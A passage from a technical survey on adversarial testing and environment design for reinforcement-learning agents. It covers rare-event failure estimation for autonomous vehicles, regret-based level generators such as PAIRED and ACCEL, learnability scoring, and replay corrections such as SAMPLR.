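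Another weakness is that the search may settle on one kind of failure. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, show this happening with a controller that balances a pendulum. They train several adversaries together and combine their episodes with importance weights to cover the different ways the pendulum can fall. Their algorithm builds on the cross-entropy method, so it still needs a graded measure of danger.

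Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, work towards an adversary that is in theory perfect for estimating a failure rate. Let v(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s will end in failure. If the environment's move a leads from s to s′, the ideal adversary makes that move with probability

$$q(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)}$$

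where p is the move's natural probability. If a move raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 1 percent, the adversary makes it ten times as often as it would naturally occur.

If the agent's own behaviour isn't random, every episode then ends in failure. The importance weight of each step is v(s)/v(s′). Multiplying these weights along an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves only v at the starting state, because v equals 1 at a failure. Each episode's weight is therefore exactly the failure probability, so a single episode would be enough to measure it.

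The rule uses v, the quantity engineers want to know, so the program by Xu and colleagues starts with a guess. After every step, it improves its estimate of v and then adjusts the adversary to match, keeping the probability of each move above a small minimum. They proved that this method converges to the ideal adversary when the number of states and actions is finite.

One test used a small grid world where the adversary moves a patch of lava and the agent fails in about 0.4 percent of episodes. The method reached a stable estimate after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing. Its episodes were about four times as long, so it reduced the number of simulated steps only ninefold. The test doesn't show that the method can get started with an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes, because at a failure rate of 0.4 percent the program encounters failures before it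 has learned anything.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Busy traffic is harder because many cars make many decisions, whose importance weights multiply. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) keep the weights manageable by rarely altering the surrounding cars' behaviour. These cars, called background vehicles, normally follow a model of recorded human driving. At dangerous moments, one of them may make an adversarial manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The researchers select the vehicle and manoeuvre using a formula called the criticality measure, which approximates the chance of a crash within about a second. A neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre.

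Training this network is also a rare-event problem, because almost nothing the background vehicles do affects safety. Feng and colleagues call a state *uncritical* if no available action there changes the expected outcome. Their algorithm deletes the data from uncritical states, which reduces gradient noise, as expected from the curse-of-rarity theorem. It then connects each critical state directly to the next critical one.

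One of the simulated crashes shows how reconnecting states helps. A car cut in and forced the tested car to brake. After 2.8 seconds, a second car changed lanes from behind and caused a crash. The simulation ran at ten steps per second, so 28 uncritical steps separated the two manoeuvres. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass information about the crash back through its value estimates for all those steps, and early in training those estimates are mostly random. Dense reinforcement learning passes the information directly from the second manoeuvre to the first.

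In that experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward of 20 for each crash. The algorithm removed 99.3 percent of steps from the training data, including every step of 80.5 percent of episodes. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining data, while the same learning algorithm made no progress when it used all the data.

An adversary that causes as many crashes as possible is useful for finding faults but poor at measuring a crash rate, because it may concentrate on crashes that hardly ever happen on real roads. For measurement, Feng and colleagues derived the reward from the variance of the importance-weighted estimate:

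$$r(x)=-\,\mathbf{1}[\text{crash}]\;\frac{P(x)}{q_\pi(x)}\;\frac{P(x)}{q_b(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the probability of episode x in natural traffic, q_π(x) is its probability under the adversary being trained, and q_b(x) is its probability under a second, fixed adversary that collects the training episodes. The adversary being trained can change only one part of the variance, and the expected reward is the negative of that part.

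The reward trains the learning adversary to make crashes more likely, even though a crash gives a negative reward and an uneventful drive gives zero. The fixed adversary determines which episodes occur in training, so the learning adversary can't escape the penalty by avoiding crashes. It can only shrink the penalty by increasing q_π(x), which makes those crashes more probable under its own policy. When Feng and colleagues let the learning adversary collect its own episodes, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. An adversary trained this way can't discover that a dangerous manoeuvre causes crashes if it never tries that manoeuvre.

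The main simulated test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in natural traffic and about once in 310 with the trained adversary, so crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent. Estimating the crash rate to within about 30 percent would take 190 million natural drives but took only 91,000 adversarial ones, about 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the increase in crashes because the adversarial crashes carry unequal weights, so the estimate needs roughly 290 of them instead of 30.

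For 25-kilometre drives, the number of tests fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two closed tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic, and got estimates of the same precision after 156 and 117 tests. They used a simplified model of human driving for the track tests, so those estimated crash rates are less informative about real roads.

The method depends on the criticality measure to flag the states that matter. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) describe a risk in an earlier testing environment that relied on a *surrogate model*, a simulated stand-in for the car under test. If the real car is unsafe in situations that the surrogate handles well, the environment seldom creates those situations, and the estimated crash rate may be too low. The same problem arises when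 a humanoid fails differently from its earlier versions. They combine several surrogates and adjust the share of each as test results come in. In simulated overtaking, this was more efficient than testing in natural traffic or with the earlier environment, but it can still miss a weakness that none of the surrogates has.

### Feeding failures back into training

Uesato and colleagues suggested adding the failures they found to the training data, but they left their agents unchanged. Training on those failures could make the predictor less useful, since the agent would no longer fail where its earlier versions did. The driving experiments give some evidence that the predictor would still work, because it quickly found failures in agents that had already trained on the tracks with sharper turns, a simple form of adversarial training.

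Feng and colleagues built their method for testing. They noted that the near misses it generates could also speed up training, but left that for future study. The same laboratory later released *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024). University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90 percent at the university's test track. Near misses occurred about a thousand times as often as crashes in simulation, so they provide much more training data. The announcement gives no crash rates, so it is hard to tell what the 90 percent means in practice.

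Henry Liu, who directs the test track, describes a *seesaw problem* in this kind of training. Engineers find a failure and train the car on variations of it, and later another side of the same problem or a new problem appears.

Guan and Li (2026) argue in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* that a recording of a crash contains moments the car already handles well and moments when no action could prevent the crash. Training on the whole recording changes the car's behaviour in both kinds of moment and may disturb its driving elsewhere. The useful moments are those in which the current policy would eventually crash but a different action could still return the car to a situation the policy handles safely.

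The method leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second one to correct its actions in those recoverable states. The correction switches off once the car is back in a safe situation. In simulations of urban driving, this cut safety incidents by 48 percent while largely preserving the original network's performance. A proof shows that the method prevents every crash that starts from a recoverable state, but it assumes that the car's current state and action fully determine its next state. It also assumes that the recoverable states are known, whereas in the experiments neural networks estimated them.

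Choosing which failures to train on can also save time. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates traffic conflicts that the car can resolve, and chooses among them by predicting the car's current ability. This method reached the safety target in 59 percent of the training steps that ordinary adversarial training took, and its final crash rate was 26 percent lower.

The shortage of examples can return even when an adversary is present throughout training. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) limits how often its adversary may attack, so that it attacks in the few moments when a driving agent is most vulnerable. These occasional attacks are closer to real risk than constant interference, but they give the agent little adversarial data to learn from.

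## How can an adversary build environments that are hard but still solvable?

An adversary that designs whole levels can place every wall in a maze or every bend in a track, so it can create hazards that random sampling would almost never produce. It can also make the task impossible, which is usually its best strategy if it is rewarded only when the agent fails.

### Worst-case return and regret

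Suppose the adversary can choose between two mazes. In maze A, walls surround the goal, so every policy gets a return of 0 and the agent learns nothing. In maze B, the best possible return is 10 and the agent gets 4. An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks A, so the agent never practises on B, where it could gain 6 points.

*Regret* is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

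$$\mathrm{Regret}_\theta(\pi)=U_\theta(\pi^{*}_\theta)-U_\theta(\pi)$$

Here θ is the level, U_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π on it, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. The regret is 0 on A and 6 on B, so an adversary that maximises regret picks B. Once the agent earns a return of 10 on B, the regret there is 0 and the adversary has to find another weakness.

Engineers can instead keep the worst-case objective and screen out impossible levels. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write levels as Python programs and kept whichever candidate gave the current agents the lowest return. The method needed hand-written functions to ensure that the levels were feasible, and the paper suggests regret as a more principled way to control difficulty. Such a check is much easier to write for a maze, where it can look for a path to the goal, than for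 driving, where it must determine whether the driver could have avoided a crash.

Regret also changes which policy is chosen, as *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows with two examples. In the first, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 and −1. A worst-case rule selects the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. In the second example, a cautious policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. Training on random levels favours one of those five because they average 80, even though each fails on one level. The cautious policy has a maximum regret of 25, against 100 for the others. Minimising the maximum regret makes the sensible choice in both examples, selecting the policy that scores 100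 and −1 in the first and the cautious policy in the second.

### How PAIRED estimates regret

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. The developer supplies a simulator with adjustable settings, and a program chooses the settings to suit the agent's current policy. Domain randomisation is the simplest case, where the program ignores the policy.

Nobody knows the best possible return on a newly built level, so their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, alongside the protagonist and uses its return as a stand-in. Each round has four steps:

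1. A neural network, the *generator*, builds a level.
2. Both agents play several episodes on it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the generator walls in the goal, both agents score 0 and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest for the easiest level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. In the maze experiments, an agent that reached the goal after T of the 250 allowed steps received 1 − 0.9T/250. If the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.93 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 20 steps and 0.28 for one that takes it 200. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

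Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist minimizes its maximum regret if the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium and the generator and antagonist cannot gain even by changing their policies together. If only the first condition holds, the protagonist still does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, since it could otherwise improve by copying the antagonist, but this guarantees little if the antagonist is weak.

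Another of their theorems connects regret with success. Suppose every return is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap. Any policy with the smallest maximum regret must therefore succeed wherever success is possible.

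The maze experiments don't meet the condition on the gap. Successes earn between 0.1 and almost 1, and failures earn 0, so successes can differ by almost 0.9 while the gap between a failure and the lowest success is only 0.1. Failing on a maze with a very long solution then adds little regret, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the protagonist learns to solve it.

### Tests on mazes and a hopper

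The training mazes were 15-by-15 grids, including the border, in which the generator placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 patch. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agent on mazes designed by a person, with 10 trials for each of five training runs. The table gives success rates on the two hardest of these mazes.

| Test level | PAIRED | Worst-case adversary | Random levels |
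|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on simple levels with a different number of blocks, although the worst-case adversary did clearly worse on one of them. Randomly placed blocks seldom form long corridors, but PAIRED's generator learned to build longer and longer passages without being given a description of a maze.

PAIRED's advantage over random levels has not held up well. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on random levels solved 76 percent of trials on eight standard test mazes, and agents trained with PAIRED did about as well. The training set-ups differ from those used in 2020, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but randomisation can evidently do far better than it did then.

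Dennis and colleagues also let adversaries twist the joints of a simulated hopper, and gradually raised the adversaries' strength from a tenth of the hopper's own to equal it. At full strength, the worst-case adversary drove the hopper's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible because the antagonist faced the same forces and had to succeed. The resulting policy also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

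### Why learned generators are unstable

A maze generator may have to set more than 169 parameters before it gets a reward, and that reward depends on two agents that are also changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the generator often settled on a narrow set of designs before training ended.

In a car-racing task, they found that the protagonist could also fall behind permanently after early tracks exploited its weaknesses. The antagonist did well even on very simple tracks, so the generator could keep earning regret from those and had no incentive to build harder ones. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily. Regret was high because the protagonist was poorly trained, even though the tracks were trivial.

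Mediratta and colleagues tried modifying PAIRED by rewarding more varied choices, making the protagonist imitate the antagonist, and replacing the generator with random edits to existing levels. With such changes, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods of the time on maze and racing tasks.

None of this guarantees an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach one, because both the generator and the agents are neural networks. Their own adversary only learns how often to use each level on a finite list:

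$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\; y^{\top}s(x)+\alpha H(y)$$

Here x is the agent's parameters, y is the list of probabilities, s(x) is the agent's regret on each level, and the entropy term H(y) rewards spreading the probability over many levels. Monette and colleagues proved that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, training reaches a point where neither can gain appreciably from a small change. In their experiments they relaxed some of the theory's assumptions because this worked better, and beat earlier methods in two of three environments. The proof requires the adversary to choose levels from the list, so it can't invent new ones.

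### Better estimates and levels built on the move

If the antagonist is weak, the generator can miss levels that the protagonist needs to train on. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so neither learns to use the key. Both fail when they need it, so the estimated regret is zero and the generator gets no reward for building such mazes.

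Other regret estimates don't use an antagonist. Two common ones tend to favour levels the agent already solves often. *TRACED* (2025) adds the agent's error in predicting the next state to one of these estimates. Its proof that this gives a tighter estimate treats an upper bound on the missing regret as the exact amount, so the improvement isn't guaranteed.

Mead and colleagues propose *maximised negative advantage*, which looks for moments when an episode went from promising to bad. The program has a neural network V that predicts the future return from each state s. At every step t, it adds the rewards so far to the predicted future return, and takes the highest total:

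$$\mathrm{Regret}\;\ge\;\max_t\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\right)-V(s_0)$$

r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. The inequality holds if the simulator is deterministic and V is exact, because a policy could repeat the same actions up to the best moment and then act as the agent normally would. The practical score averages a similar quantity over the episode.

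V is inexact and may be too high for an impossible level, so the program gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This rule is sensible for mazes, but it would also exclude a survivable hazard until the agent had survived it once by luck.

Their second proposal, *dynamic environment generation*, builds the level while the agent explores it. The generator fills in each square only when the agent can see it. The generator therefore receives its reward in small portions, soon after the choices that caused them, and makes no choices about squares the agent never sees.

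The table gives average success rates on hand-designed test mazes. All three methods use the new regret estimate. Level replay stores high-scoring random levels and trains the agent on them again.

| Training levels | Generator builds the whole level first | Level replay | Dynamic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes, 13 × 13 | 34% | 92% | 96% |
| Key and door, 13 × 13 | 8% | 84% | 93% |
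| Key and door, 17 × 17 | not tested | 77% | 78% |
| Key and door, 21 × 21 | not tested | 43% | 80% |

At 13 by 13 with keys, ACCEL, a replay variant that edits stored levels, reached 90 percent, so dynamic generation clearly helps only at the largest size. At that size, useful levels are too rare among random ones for replay to find enough of them. Dynamic generation took about four times as long to train as the replay methods. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, dynamic generation solved 49 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent for ACCEL with an older regret estimate. Dynamic generation also requires knowing which settings determine what the agent is about to see, which is simple in a grid but difficult for a robot with a camera.

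### When the highest regret cannot fall

Even when regret is computed exactly, an adversary that maximizes it can get stuck on environments where the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the goal is on the left or the right and the agent can't see which. The correct side earns 1 and the wrong side earns −1. Guessing at random earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1 on both versions, and no policy can reduce it on both. On the example's ordinary mazes, the regret is never more than 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

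The same could happen on a road where a van may or may not hide a child. The best speed differs between the two cases, and the agent has to choose its speed before it can tell which case it is in.

In one experiment, the agent had to choose the one correct lever out of 64. On some levels it could see which lever was correct. On the others it had to guess, and the rewards and penalties were ten times as large. Guessing leaves a regret of about 19.7, while the regret can't exceed 2 when the correct lever is visible, so level replay with exact regret trained almost entirely on levels where it was hidden. The agent learned to guess as well as possible but failed on the levels where it could see the correct lever.

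The proposed refinement solves a series of games. The first is the usual one, which produces a policy with the smallest maximum regret. The algorithm then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and solves the game again on the rest. The agent may change its behaviour only in situations it can distinguish from the earlier ones. In theory, each round preserves the original regret bound and can lower, but not raise, the worst regret on the remaining levels.

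With this refinement, the agent always pulled the correct lever when it could see the answer. In a similar test with simulated robots, the half-cheetah's return was 321, compared with −19 under ordinary regret training. But Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause stagnation, which they say has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their algorithm also has to determine whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is often impractical.

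*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does not use regret, because a high-regret level may be far beyond what the agent can currently learn. It makes a trial update on each level and scores the level by the squared size of the change in the agent's parameters. For a small step along the exact gradient, this score is proportional to the agent's improvement on that level. On 12 test mazes, the middle half of its results averaged 96.4 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for the best of four other methods, which did not include PAIRED. But a lucky guess in a T-maze also changes the parameters, so this score might not prevent stagnation.

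### What a regret bound promises about catastrophes

If a policy's maximum regret is B, its expected return on every level is within B of the best achievable there. The bound applies however rarely the level occurs, which is an advantage over CVaR for rare hazards. It holds only for levels that the adversary can choose, and only if training has found the maximum regret. It also doesn't guarantee a high return on levels where the best achievable return is low.

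If a crash scores −1,000 and a level begins with a lorry across the road, too close for any driver to stop, every policy scores −1,000 and the regret is zero. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing this level, and a policy with a maximum regret of 10 can still crash on it every time.

The designer can change this by scoring crashes by severity. If braking reduced the penalty to 600, an agent that didn't brake would have a regret of 400. Starting the level ten seconds earlier could raise the regret further. A careful driver might then slow down in time, and a careless one would have a regret close to 1,000.

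Even the smallest achievable bound on regret may be large. If two roads look identical but the agent must swerve left on one and right on the other to avoid a crash, the best it can do is guess. It then loses an average of 500 points on each road, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

Regret also compares *expected* returns, so a rare event within a level may barely change it. If a tyre bursts at random in one of every 100,000 episodes on a level, and the agent then loses 1,000 points in an avoidable crash, this adds only 0.01 to its regret. For the adversary to target this danger, the designer has to make the burst tyre one of the settings that the adversary controls. A level where the tyre always bursts then has a regret of 1,000.

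## What does replaying past failures add, and what does it distort?

Training a generator to find the agent's weaknesses is difficult, so it is often easier to store the situations that gave the agent trouble and replay them. If the program stores a hazard that turns up once in 100,000 episodes, the agent can practise on it hundreds of times.

### Replaying single steps

The method began with single *transitions*. A transition is a record of one time step: the state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state. Some reinforcement learning algorithms keep these records in a memory and learn from each one several times. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, worked with a memory of a million transitions from Atari games. The standard algorithm drew from it uniformly and used each transition about eight times. They drew surprising transitions more often,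 and measured surprise by the *temporal-difference error*

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

where V is the predicted future return, s and s′ are the states before and after the step, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The error is large when a step turns out much better or worse than predicted. The chance of drawing a transition is proportional to |δ| raised to some power between 0 and 1, and a power of 0 gives uniform sampling.

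Prioritised replay can speed up learning from rare events. In one artificial task, the agent has to make n correct choices in a row to earn any reward, so random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about once in 65,000 tries when n is 16. When its memory held a single success among many failures, the agent learned the task with far fewer updates using prioritised replay than using uniform replay. On Atari, prioritised replay beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 games.

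Schaul and colleagues used importance weights to correct for the over-sampling, partly at first and fully by the end of training. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same formulas in a method for training language models.

### Replaying whole levels

Policy gradient algorithms need fresh episodes from the current policy, so stored transitions from earlier versions of the agent are of limited use to them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) therefore stores levels and has the agent play them again. This only requires a simulator that can rebuild a level from an identifier, such as a random seed.

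Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one. After the episode, it gives the level a score S, the average size of the gap between the return that the value network predicted at each step and the return estimated afterwards. It replays level i with probability

$$P_i=(1-\rho)\,\frac{\mathrm{rank}(S_i)^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \mathrm{rank}(S_j)^{-1/\beta}}+\rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}$$

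The first term gives more weight to levels with high scores. The highest score has rank 1, and a smaller β concentrates replay on the top ranks. The second term gives more weight to *stale* levels, which the agent has not played for a long time. Here c is the number of episodes so far, C_i is the episode in which the agent last played level i, and the constant ρ sets the share of replays that depend on staleness.

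Suppose the program has stored three levels, ranked first, second and third, which the agent last played 1, 4 and 15 episodes ago. With β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the first level has 1,024 times the score-based weight of the second, so it gets almost all of the score term. The staleness term gives the levels 5, 20 and 75 percent. Combining the two terms gives replay probabilities of 71, 6 and 23 percent.

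Scores go out of date as the agent changes, so the program needs the staleness term. It may have given a level a low score when the agent was too weak to learn anything there, and it can correct that score only by having the agent play the level again. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that sampling by score alone or staleness alone did considerably worse than uniform sampling on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. With both terms, level replay significantly improved results on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games.

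The usefulness of replay for rare hazards depends largely on whether the stored level reproduces the hazard. If the seed fixes a pedestrian's path, one surprising crash gives the level a high score, and the agent meets the same pedestrian again. If a tyre bursts by chance during the episode, replaying the level will almost always produce an uneventful drive, and the level's score falls. A level on which the agent always crashes also gets a low score once the value network has learned to predict the crash. Jiang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the agent away from levels that are still too hard.

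Replay also can't reach failures that have never occurred in training, which is why rerunning past failures missed some of the humanoids' falls.

### Training only on replayed levels

In the original method, the agent also learns from each new random level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues argued against this in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). In their robust variant, the agent plays new levels only so the program can score them, and its policy changes only after episodes on replayed levels.

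Their argument treats training as a game in which one teacher supplies a fraction p of the levels and maximises regret, while another supplies the rest at random. At equilibrium, the agent's maximum regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$2\,(B^{+}-B^{-})(1-p)$$

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If half of the levels are random, this gap equals the entire range of returns, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If p is 1, the gap disappears. As with PAIRED, nothing guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium.

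On test mazes, the robust variant beat both the original method and training on random levels, and in under 250 million steps it surpassed the results PAIRED reached after 3 billion. In a car-racing task, agents trained on random tracks defined by up to 12 points and were tested on copies of 20 Formula One circuits too complex to define with 12 points. The robust variant did significantly better on these circuits than the original method, although it learned from only half as many episodes.

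The theorem requires the score to measure regret, so Jiang and colleagues replaced the original score with two alternatives. The first, *positive value loss*, counts only the moments when things went better than predicted. An unexpected crash therefore adds nothing to the score, and the program may discard the level unless the agent also has an unexpectedly good moment there. The second compares the agent's best return so far on the level with its predicted return. If the agent has only crashed there, its best return is that of a crash, and the score is again low. The original score ignores whether a surprise is good or bad, so it would have kept the level in both cases.

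### Editing stored levels

Replay depends on random sampling to find useful levels. *ACCEL* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*) also makes small random changes to levels that the agent has just replayed. In mazes, it starts with empty rooms and adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal. The agent plays each edited level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level only if its estimated regret is high. Because each edit starts from an already useful level, the mazes become complex much faster than random ones.

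ACCEL's typical success rate on the test mazes was close to 100 percent, compared with under 80 percent for robust level replay. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a more recent method that arranges levels in sequences from easy to hard and makes the next edit only once the agent has mastered the current level. The method did better than ACCEL on mazes and on a simulated two-legged walker.

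ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret, so like the cross-entropy method it needs milder cases to guide it towards severe ones. A hazard that requires a parked van, a child behind it and a wet road may have no milder cases that raise regret. If adding the van alone leaves regret unchanged, the regret score does not favour keeping that edit and building on it.

### Learnability

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether the usual estimates of regret select useful levels. They collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100 percent, and compared each level's score with the agent's success rate. One estimate, positive value loss, often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. Another, based on the best past return, correlated slightly with success but not with whether the agent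 still had something to learn.

Sampling for Learnability (SFL) scores each level directly by its *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds and has a good example to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. SFL typically tests the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on a mixture of these and new random levels before SFL selects again.

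To test SFL, the researchers drew 10,000 random solvable levels and found those on which each agent did worst. They then ran the agent on those levels again, because an agent can do badly on a level by chance. In the navigation task, all methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on the worst levels. Scoring levels by their true failure rate worked about as well as SFL, but only when the researchers removed all impossible levels beforehand.

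So learnability helps with an agent's weakest levels. Failures that are already very rare are another matter:

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 99.999% | 0.00001 |

Learnability, p(1 − p), is highest when the success rate p is 50 percent. A level on which the agent fails once in 100,000 tries scores about 25,000 times lower. In practice its score would almost certainly be zero, because the program estimates p from a handful of episodes, which are unlikely to include a failure. Learnability also doesn't measure how bad a failure is, so missing the goal by a metre counts the same as killing a pedestrian.

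An agent with an overall failure rate of one in 100,000 may still fail far more often on some levels. Suppose it fails half the time on one level in 50,000 and never fails on the others. That level has the maximum learnability, so SFL would select it if it were sampled. But a sample of 5,000 levels has only about a 10 percent chance of including it.

SFL applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, without chance events. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return on a level, which would take severity into account. If a crash incurs a 1,000-point penalty and happens once in 100,000 episodes, the variance is about 0.00001 × 1,000² = 10, which is 40 times the variance of a one-point reward that the agent gets half the time. Estimating the variance due to crashes would still require seeing a crash.

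Learnability has still become a common way to choose levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses it for Craftax, a large survival game. A language model writes new levels as Python programs, each a variation on a stored level chosen by learnability, and the agent later replays them according to the level replay formula. The average return was 17 percent higher than with the best earlier method, and the agent won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods had never won. These fights were hard because the agent lacked intermediate skills, which is a different problem from that of a car that drives well but crashes once in a million trips.

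### When replay changes the odds

Replaying hard levels can teach the agent wrong probabilities, as any uncorrected over-sampling can. The main example in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) is black ice, which a driver can't see in advance. If the program replays icy roads often, the agent learns that any road is probably icy and drives slowly in good weather.

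Replay distorts the best policy only when the agent can't observe the hazard. An agent that can see the ice can learn to drive slowly on icy roads and normally on dry ones, and the mixture of roads in training doesn't change the best policy for either. When the ice is hidden, the best speed depends on how likely ice is, and replay changes that likelihood.

In one experiment, an agent walks through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct on 70 percent of levels and earns 3 points, while a correct banana earns 10. Always choosing the banana therefore earns 3 points on average, compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple. But a program that maximises regret keeps switching to levels where the agent's current favourite is wrong, so the agent keeps changing its choice. Training with robust level replay did worse than training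 on random levels.

Here the remedy was simple. The program chose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at its true frequency. With ice, this would leave the agent with very little practice on icy roads. The authors therefore developed *SAMPLR*, which lets the program choose icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them. At every step, it does the following:

1. It calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given the true frequencies and everything the agent has observed so far in the episode.
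2. It draws a condition from those probabilities and sets a second simulator to match.
3. It carries out the agent's action in the second simulator and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state.

In the racing experiment, the share of icy track varied from day to day and averaged about 6 percent. When an icy track is replayed, the agent at first learns from outcomes in which about 6 percent of the track ahead is icy, so it has no reason to drive very slowly. If 10 of the first 20 tiles turn out to be icy, Bayes' rule raises the expected share to 31 percent, and the agent learns to drive on a day that is evidently icy. Random sampling would rarely produce such days.

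The table gives average returns on the Formula One circuits. In the third column, the tracks came from replay, and the program sampled ice at its true frequency.

| Share of track with ice | Random levels | Robust replay | Replay with true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
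| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR handled heavy ice better than the other methods and did no worse in ordinary conditions. Uncorrected replay did worst in all conditions because, unexpectedly, it showed the agent less ice than random sampling did. Estimated regret rises with returns, which are higher on dry tracks, so replay favored those tracks. Replay scores can therefore also reduce an agent's exposure to a hazard.

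SAMPLR avoids the long products of importance weights that make other corrections noisy, but it needs a simulator that can be set to any state. Like importance sampling, it also requires knowing the hazard's true frequency and having some chance of sampling every condition that occurs in reality.

### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

Most of these results come from mazes and simple racing games. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026), Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas ran a much broader comparison. They trained each of five simulated four-legged robots with 14 *curricula*, or ways of choosing training levels, five times per combination, for 350 runs in total. Eight numbers described each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. The robots could not see the ground. An attempt succeeded if the robot travelled a set distance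 without falling.

The simplest adaptive curriculum came from ordinary robotics practice and doesn't store past levels or estimate regret. Each group of 32 simulated robots gets one random terrain, flattened to a low difficulty. If at least half of the robots succeed, the terrain becomes a step harder. If they cover too little ground, it becomes a step easier.

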